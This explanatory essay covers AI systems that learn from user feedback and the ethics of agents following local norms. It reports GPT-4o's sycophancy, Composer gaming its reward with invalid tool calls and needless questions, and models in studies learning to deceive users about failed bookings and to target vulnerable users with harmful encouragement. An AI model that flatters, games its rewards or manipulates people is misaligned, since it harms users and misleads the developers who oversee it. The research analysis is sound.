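On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version, finishing the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

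OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

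A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, but users rate the flattering answer 3 points higher. The combined reward switches from favouring the candid answer to favouring the flattering one when the weight on users' ratings rises above 40%.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said the ratings and the update's changes to how the model used memory and more recent data may each have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its post reports no experiment that separates the effects, so the case doesn't show how sycophantic the ratings alone would have made the model.

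OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one by giving it to a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and went ahead with the launch.

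The A/B tests could hardly have caught the fault, because they measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the reward. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on both the tests and the reward. OpenAI's guidelines for the model discourage sycophancy, so the ratings did not correctly measure what the company wanted. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

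### Retraining several times a day

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a much faster cycle at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Its Composer model writes and edits code for users. Each round of training works as follows:

1. People use the current version of Composer, and Cursor converts their responses into rewards.
2. Cursor adjusts the model's weights, using billions of tokens from these interactions.
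3. It runs the new version through its standard tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so all or nearly all of the data are on-policy. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

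Composer also found two ways to hack the reward. It often calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. The second hack arose because part of the reward depended on the quality of edits. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

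Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their code to work and will object if it doesn't, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. As they acknowledge, this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Cursor also discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring, not through users' complaints. Programmers can at least run the code they receive, whereas a ChatGPT user who enjoys flattery may never report a fault.

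Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code differs from the general pattern. Training on one firm's reactions would teach the model that firm's naming rules and preferred layout, which its programmers would probably welcome. If they also approve of skipping security checks to save time, the same reward would teach the model to skip them.

An older chatbot also changed its behaviour in response to users, but how it did so is less clear. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Tay's website said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Some of the messages were copied from users, who could write "repeat after me" and have Tay post whatever followed,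 according to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, but eWeek also reports that Tay later produced offensive messages of its own. None of these accounts explains whether conversations changed Tay's model or mentions a reward, so Tay is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from users.

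### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message can be more informative than a rating, because it may say what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on such messages without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers in a full sentence, and the user complains. The method then works as follows:

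1. The model reads the original request again, this time together with the complaint.
2. It calculates how probable each token of its first answer now is.
3. Training makes a token less likely if the complaint lowered its probability and more likely if the complaint raised it, in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio.

For example, if the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal for that word is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3. The "YES" keeps its high probability, so training hardly changes it. A thumbs-down would instead count against the whole answer.

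Training on about 14,000 real conversations improved Qwen3-8B on all five tests that Kleine Buening and colleagues used. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on the general-request test and from 83.9 to 85.0 on the instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and programming prompts.

These gains came from fixed conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in training had no influence on the users. To study adaptation to one person over time, the researchers used simulated users with different preferences. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the reward of whoever is replying, so it would also learn that person's mistakes and customs. If users often insist that a correct answer is wrong, and the model accepts this when it reads their messages,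 training could teach it to give the wrong answer before anyone objects.

### When thanks are not approval

The effects of months of such learning depend on which reactions the system accepts as evidence of success. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gave small language models simulated jobs by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had 30 tasks a day in an online shop. The table gives the model's average scores out of 100 on tasks it never trained on. Before any learning, the model scored about 13.

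| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

A one-week test would have made self-judgement look fairly successful. In a separate experiment, five models judged themselves with the help of users' reactions for a year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

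Kongsilp then tried a separate, fixed judge that the model couldn't alter and that read only the user's request and reaction. With simulated users who behaved more like people, three of the five models collapsed after the first night and mostly stopped completing purchases. Each had trained on between one and three failures that the judge took for successes. In one case the model had bought nothing, but the user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" There were so few training examples that night that a single failure could make up most of the training.

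An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so the models got about two lessons a day instead of about twenty. By day 60 the same four models had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though over 90% of their lessons were still genuine successes. Kongsilp does not know why they declined.

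A user's reaction is an unreliable reward when the user can't see the result, even if the system reads the reaction perfectly. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether their booking had changed. They sincerely thanked the agent after many failures, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. The success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its success rate, to 13%, perhaps because nearly three quarters of those training examples came from airline tasks, on which the small models succeeded more often.

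Across 97 fourteen-day runs in the shop, models that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces little except failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the models started from about the same level. Of the 20 models whose judge read users' reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below.

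The study used small models and simulated users, and in the shop the models mostly learned to finish a purchase. But politeness is a custom, and people in some places may be more likely than people elsewhere to thank an assistant for a failed attempt. A judge built for one community could therefore misread users in another, and a system that learned from its verdicts would do its job worse there, even if both communities wanted the same thing.

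### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Kongsilp's customers gave misleading thanks without any prompting, but a model can also learn to elicit misleading approval from users, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other models, which also rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

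| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to discourage the user from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
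| A user asks about politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although it rarely showed most of them at the start. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2 (up to 27 billion parameters), also became more harmful.

In these runs all users gave feedback that the model could exploit, which is unrealistic for the conversations about temptation. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in those conversations prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

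Averages can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose sound advice earns approval from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earns it from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the three possible policies have these approval rates:

| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
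| Encouragement for vulnerable users, sound advice for the rest | 80.2% |

A company that compared the first and last policies in an A/B test would see approval rise by 1.4 percentage points and might release the last one, even though it is worse. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did little to reveal the problem, because the models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

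Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The extra examples improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

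The researchers tested no real users, and they acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. Their results matter if at least a small minority of people reward bad advice and the model can identify them. A model has less opportunity to target paid raters because it usually has no information about the person who will score its answer. A deployed assistant with a memory has much more information about its users. It could use this to follow each user's customs or to exploit each user's weaknesses, and training on user approval rewards both.

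### Competing for an audience

Companies also have a commercial reason to train on audience reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the more popular version. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

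The table gives results for that variant. A model that performs only as well as its untrained version wins 50% of comparisons with it, so the gain is the number of points above 50. The last two columns give the share of messages in which another language model found each problem.

| Model and task | Gain in wins | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
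| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
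| | | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Nine of the ten measures rose, though most changes were small in absolute terms. The one that fell was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which also won more often, so training for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more often. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased wins more raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

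To check the simulated audience, El and Zou asked people to choose between product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The trained model's advantage in sales therefore carried over to human readers, though this doesn't show that misrepresentation caused it.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the original product descriptions, so, like Kongsilp's customers, they had no way to check the claims. In one example, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which nothing in the description supported. Competition adds to the pressure to make such claims, because a seller whose model sticks to the description may lose customers to one whose model doesn't, and much of the resulting harm falls on the public.

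### When exposure changes what people approve of

In these experiments, users' tastes mostly stayed the same while the model learned to satisfy or exploit them. An agent can also change users' tastes. Suppose an assistant can answer in one of two styles. Style B's approval rate stays at 60%. Style A's starts at 50% and rises by 5 percentage points each time the assistant uses it, up to 90%, because people get used to it. The table gives the expected number of approvals if the assistant uses one style throughout.

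| Rounds | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 12 |

An agent that maximises approval uses B if the run lasts three rounds and A if it lasts twenty. A gets less approval at first, but it changes the users in a way that gets more later. Discounting later rewards has a similar effect to shortening the run. In an endless run, A is better whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.68.

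An agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to change anyone's taste, but it can still do so by accident. If it explores by using A in 5% of rounds, it will take about 60 rounds, on average, to use A three times. A's approval rate will then be 65%, and an agent whose estimates keep up with the change will switch to A. A researcher who arrived at this point would find that the community preferred A and might conclude that the agent had adapted to a local norm, when the agent had created that norm.

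Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. In the dynamic version, each reward function R_θ depends on a person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a taken in state s can change both the surroundings and the person, with probability

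P(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a).

The value of a single event can therefore depend on which version of the person judges it. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first and scores it −100. Seeing the material makes him a believer, and he then scores more of it at +100. Over three steps, a system that keeps showing it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while one that leaves Bob alone gets 0. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, although the original Bob would never want it to.

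We can't tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong. Suppose Bob hates practising the violin at first but comes to love it, and the scores are the same. Many people would approve of a teacher who kept him practising. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts that the formal model leaves out, such as whether the influence was legitimate.

### Why none of eight objectives is enough

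Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count when a person changes.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval of each event by the person at that moment | It can pay to change people so that they approve more later |
| Final reward | Approval of the whole run by the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
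| Initial reward | Approval of the whole run by the person at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | Approval by the person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person develop in a better way |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time approval, provided the person develops as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
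| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | Approval by one version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Outcomes that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Which of the two answer styles scores higher depends on the choice of reward. Under real-time reward, B scores higher over three rounds and A over twenty. Under initial reward, B always scores higher, because users initially approve of A only 50% of the time. Under final reward, A scores higher even over three rounds. Users approve of A 65% of the time after three uses, and applying that rate to all three rounds gives A 1.95 against B's 1.8. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles final reward, since raters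 judge an answer after reading it, when it may have already influenced their opinion.

Optimizing for a person's original preferences does not always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that optimized for his original preference would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one even though he was unhappy. Optimizing for the final reward would avoid this, but it would also allow the system to convert Bob.

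Shorter planning doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans over fewer steps can influence users in fewer ways and has less time to make up for any reward lost in influencing them, but it also ignores later harm. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today and makes users trust the service less tomorrow. A system that considers only today's clicks will show it, while one that plans further ahead may learn not to.

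The most cautious of the eight objectives requires a system to satisfy every version of a person that its actions could produce. In the conspiracy example, the original Bob objects to any exposure, so the system has to do nothing. A tutor could have the same problem if one possible version of the student preferred ignorance. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

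### How retraining on fixed data closes a similar loop

A system can affect its own training data without reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies supervised models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The records the bank then uses to retrain its model seem to confirm its prediction, even though each training run uses a fixed data set.

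Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Here θ describes the model, not a person's cognitive state. Repeated retraining chooses each new model to fit the data produced by its predecessor:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model itself produced. These can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Their formula also fits a video service that promotes whatever it expects people to like. Suppose the share of a group that clicks on a type of video is

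share who click = 0.6 + 0.3 × (predicted share − 0.5).

The service starts by predicting 50%, and 60% of the group click. It retrains and predicts 60%, which leads to more promotion, and 63% click. The next two rounds give 63.9% and 64.2%, and the process settles at about 64.3%. At that point the prediction is correct, but only because the service has changed how people behave.

A model that accounted for its own influence could get a lower loss by making a less accurate prediction. If it predicts 75%, 67.5% of people click. The prediction is too high, but it moves people towards a more predictable choice, and the average squared error falls from about 0.230 to 0.225. Repeated retraining doesn't optimise for this effect, because it treats each data set as given. An agent that optimised over the whole loop would use it to lower its loss, just as the assistant that plans for twenty rounds chooses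 style A. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can also be written as a reinforcement learning problem.

Retraining settles down only if people don't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how sharply the gradient of the loss can change, and γ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum (it isn't the discount factor). Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. When the data change too much in response to the model, retraining may never converge. For example, if a road is clear whenever a service predicts a traffic jam and jammed whenever it predicts a clear road, retraining on yesterday's traffic gives the wrong prediction every day.

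The proof requires a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to them by measuring how the data change with a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data no matter when a company uses it. This assumption excludes lasting changes in taste, such as users getting used to style A, because users' responses then depend on what they have already seen.

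Even without lasting changes, retraining can widen differences between communities. Suppose that 60% of people in one town and 55% in another would click on a video if the service predicted 50% in both. If people react as strongly as before, the click rate after repeated retraining settles at 64.3% in the first town and 57.1% in the second. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to about 7, and a researcher who saw only the latest records would attribute the whole gap to local taste.

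## When should an agent follow local norms?

An agent can know exactly which norms a community enforces without knowing whether it should follow them. Most writers on this question want an agent to adopt some local customs and refuse others. They disagree about whether a community's approval is normally reason enough to act or only evidence to weigh against something else.

### The case for conformity

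The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who disagree deeply can live together because shared norms settle or prevent many of their conflicts.
2. Norms contain knowledge that no single member of the community could explain.
3. Norms let strangers predict one another's behaviour.
4. An agent that ignores norms, or keeps only those whose purpose it understands, therefore puts these benefits at risk.

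Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, defend the first premise. They reject the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover and pursue. In their view, societies stay together despite lasting disagreement because they have courts, legislatures and everyday habits such as taking turns. They also think a single standard of behaviour for all AI systems would serve people badly. For example, an assistant can swear when it works with comedy writers but not when it works with kindergarten teachers, and a standard meant to cover both would suit neither group.

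In support of the second premise, *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rely on inherited practices without knowing why they work, even when finding food. Like the agents in the berry simulation, people have trouble telling a vital rule from an arbitrary one, so an agent that drops every rule it can't justify may drop one that protects people. But norms also spread by accident or because powerful people favour them, so a norm's survival is only weak evidence that it is useful.

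### What pointless rules can do

A formal model supports the third premise. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. Following a "silly rule" has no direct benefit for others, though the rule may mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

One example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. They mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers. A robot could leave out the smoke and the dark feathers and still make arrows that fly, but it would break Awá norms.

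Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members to find out what such rules contribute:

1. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. Nobody knows the share of punishers.
2. Each interaction pairs a possible victim with a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher.
3. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change.
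4. Punishers pay a small cost in every interaction to signal that they will punish.
5. Members revise their estimate of the share of punishers, and leave if staying no longer seems worthwhile.

Ignoring losses from signalling, membership benefits an agent when more than half the members are punishers. Suppose 60% are, but a shock has left everyone so unsure that a member's belief carries the weight of only two observations. Meeting one non-punisher then lowers the member's estimate from 60% to 40%. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, the member sees about nine other bystanders for each one who could make them lose a point, and can correct the mistake with little loss.

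When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with many silly rules still existed after 250 periods, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of agents were punishers, group membership was harmful. Groups with many silly rules then broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

These benefits disappear if members lose too many points to the rules. With 60% punishers, a member gains an average of 0.1 points per important interaction, since each member is the victim half the time and a victim expects to gain 0.2. If signalling uses 0.02 points per interaction and nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a punisher loses 0.2 points for each important interaction. Groups like this collapsed quickly in the simulation. Silly rules also brought only losses when members already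 had a reliable estimate of the share of punishers.

In the model, a group benefits from having many rules that take little effort to follow, but it could swap one silly rule for another without loss. The model contains no AI agents, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would weaken a human group. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents unaware of norms could erode the informal understandings that social order depends on.

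### Standards that belong to a role

An agent might follow the standards of its job instead of those of a whole community. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant respects the user's values, admits when it is unsure of them, and may refuse to harm other people.

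They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants. People with different values may also find it easier to agree on what a job requires than on how to rank every possible outcome.

This argument favours standards that people have negotiated, or would accept if they negotiated, over whatever a community happens to approve of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that many social norms are oppressive.

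### The case against

The first objection is that approval can sustain injustice. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that people sometimes want things that harm them or want to control how others live. People who have had few opportunities may also come to expect and want very little, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. An agent that learned from what an oppressed group seemed to want could therefore help keep the group oppressed.

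Defenders of local norms accept much of this. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. Some of these tasks are administrative chores that the paper elsewhere gives as examples of appropriate behaviour that helps everyone.

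A second objection is that the people who sanction most may not represent those affected. Suppose 5 people in an office of 100 dislike a practice and each complain about it 20 times a month, while the other 95 like it and each say so once a month. The agent receives 100 complaints and 95 compliments, and could conclude that most people disapprove. The views of a true majority can also mislead the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice some forms of discrimination, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm.

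The third objection concerns logic. According to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), the fact that many people find bluffing acceptable does not show that it is acceptable. The premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people would close this gap, but the paper rejects it because people often behave badly. If developers removed bad behaviour from the data, the machine's ethics would come from their principles instead of from observation. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too.

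*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that more data cannot solve this problem. A person who picks option A may be acting on conviction, on a whim or out of conformity. Better data could sometimes distinguish these motives, for example by showing that people choose differently when nobody is watching. But even data proving that people sincerely believed in A wouldn't show that A was right.

### How each side answers the other

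Defenders of conformity can supply the missing moral premise by arguing that peaceful coexistence is valuable and that following norms usually supports it. This answers the logical objection, but it justifies following a norm only where the norm helps people live together, so critics can ask for evidence that it does.

Defenders can also ask whose judgement should replace the community's. Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue that trying to build one correct morality into AI risks coercing everyone who disagrees with it. Gabriel largely agrees, arguing that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, and that building it into powerful machines could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons.

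A further reply is that communities correct their own mistakes. A norm can collapse quickly once people who privately dislike it find that the cost of saying so has fallen. But agents trained on past approval could slow this process. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the risk with a mathematical model in which each person has an AI assistant. At every step:

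- the values that suit current conditions move by an amount v;
- the person closes a share w of the gap between their own values and those suited to current conditions;
- the assistant pulls the person towards its record of their values with strength α;
- the assistant updates this record at rate λ.

If everyone in a group changes together and conditions move steadily in one direction, the equations imply that people's values eventually trail behind conditions by

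(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. A fairly influential assistant that updates slowly (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05) raises the lag to 0.5. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the lag is only 0.14. The model therefore gives a reason to avoid outdated norms but not current ones. It is also a poor guide to when people should resist a norm, because it measures success by how well someone's values fit their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity.

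### Three cases

Patients at a clinic in one town expect an assistant to use their title and surname, while patients in another town expect first names. Either custom is easy to follow and harms nobody, so both sides would agree that the assistant should conform. But suppose the clinic's staff call male doctors "Doctor" and female doctors by their first names. This custom is just as easy to follow, but it may affect whose advice patients trust. An agent that treated all forms of address as silly rules would miss this difference between the customs.

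Taking turns in a queue directly benefits the people waiting, so it is an important rule in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense. The method is largely arbitrary, and people may stand in line, take a number or ask who arrived last. An agent should normally use the local method, since any other could look like pushing in. If it can't follow both the local method and the order of arrival, it should keep to the order of arrival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that treats all enforced rules as equally important would make such choices badly.

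An agent also needs to know when to make an exception to turn-taking. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating a rule as a stored answer to what the people affected would agree to. An "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over. Similarly, people in line at a pharmacy would probably agree to let someone having an asthma attack go first. They might not agree to a custom of serving rich customers first, even if everyone were used to it.

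Suppose a warehouse uses an agent to handle complaints, and managers reward it for closing those from agency workers without investigation. Someone might argue that this norm reflects experience, because most earlier complaints from these workers were mistaken. The agent can't check that claim while it closes the complaints uninvestigated, so the company would have to investigate a sample of them.

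The model of silly rules doesn't support this norm either. The norm affects other people, so it isn't silly, and following it harms them, so it isn't important in the model's sense. The simulation included no rules of this kind.

A standard based on the agent's role seems to help, since a complaints handler should examine complaints, but the managers could define the job as keeping the number of complaints down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour requiring a standard to be justifiable to each person with a stake in it, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The agency workers could reasonably reject the managers' standard. The argument from coexistence leads to the same conclusion if agency workers count as members of the community, because the norm takes away their means of settling disputes.

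### Local custom within wider limits

A common compromise is to let agents follow local custom within limits that hold everywhere. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls for a fair public process to choose an assistant's principles, which could vary to some degree with local customs. Leibo and colleagues would let communities shape the AI systems they use, subject to "broader societal constraints". They regard even the condemnation of war crimes as a historical achievement that people have to defend rather than a timeless truth.

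Gabriel considers using human rights to set the wider limits, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions support them for different reasons. Rights that only forbid harm have wide support but give little guidance, and adding rights to goods such as education or health care would give more guidance but have less support.

The warehouse example raises the same difficulty. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* would forbid an agent to harm others severely or permanently. This limit would probably stop the agent from ignoring a complaint about a missing safety guard, but might let it ignore one about unfair shifts. A requirement to treat all workers equally would cover both complaints, though people disagree more about what equal treatment means.

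The main objection to the compromise is that someone has to choose the limits, and that person has also been shaped by a particular culture. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always contain assumptions from a particular moral tradition. Gabriel's own evidence partly supports this. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. The meaning of the principles also varied between documents.

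One reply is that a principle's origin doesn't determine who has reason to accept it. A rule against torture might protect people in every country even if it was written in only one. Gabriel also discusses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Not knowing these things prevents people from favouring themselves, but the method assumes that people are free and equal, which some communities deny.

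Even without universal limits, someone has to decide whose norms count as local. In the warehouse, the relevant community could be the managers, the whole workforce or the town, and their norms might differ. Leibo and colleagues propose dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. That makes it harder for one group to impose its customs, but someone must still decide which of them prevails when they disagree.

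### Whether agents can recognise a norm

The dispute so far has assumed that an agent knows the local norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, that joined two other agents to answer difficult questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary, so the newcomer couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

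With only a memory of earlier discussions, the newcomer didn't learn the norms reliably, even when it used a more powerful model. Adding a separate component that edited its answers to fit the group helped considerably. But when the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. Systems that followed the norm better tended to copy more of these habits.

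Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Preschool children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the language models mostly did not become more selective. With the strongest editing model, both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell by more than half. The experiment used one kind of task and a small model as the newcomer, so other agents may do better. Still, an agent told to follow local norms could copy one other agent's habits instead.

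### Disagreements about facts and about values

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do people trust one another less when agents ignore arbitrary norms? | Fact | Comparisons of groups with and without such agents |
| Can an agent tell an enforced norm from a habit? | Fact | Tests in which only some common behaviours affect how others respond |
| Are the agency workers' complaints justified? | Mostly fact | An investigation of a random sample |
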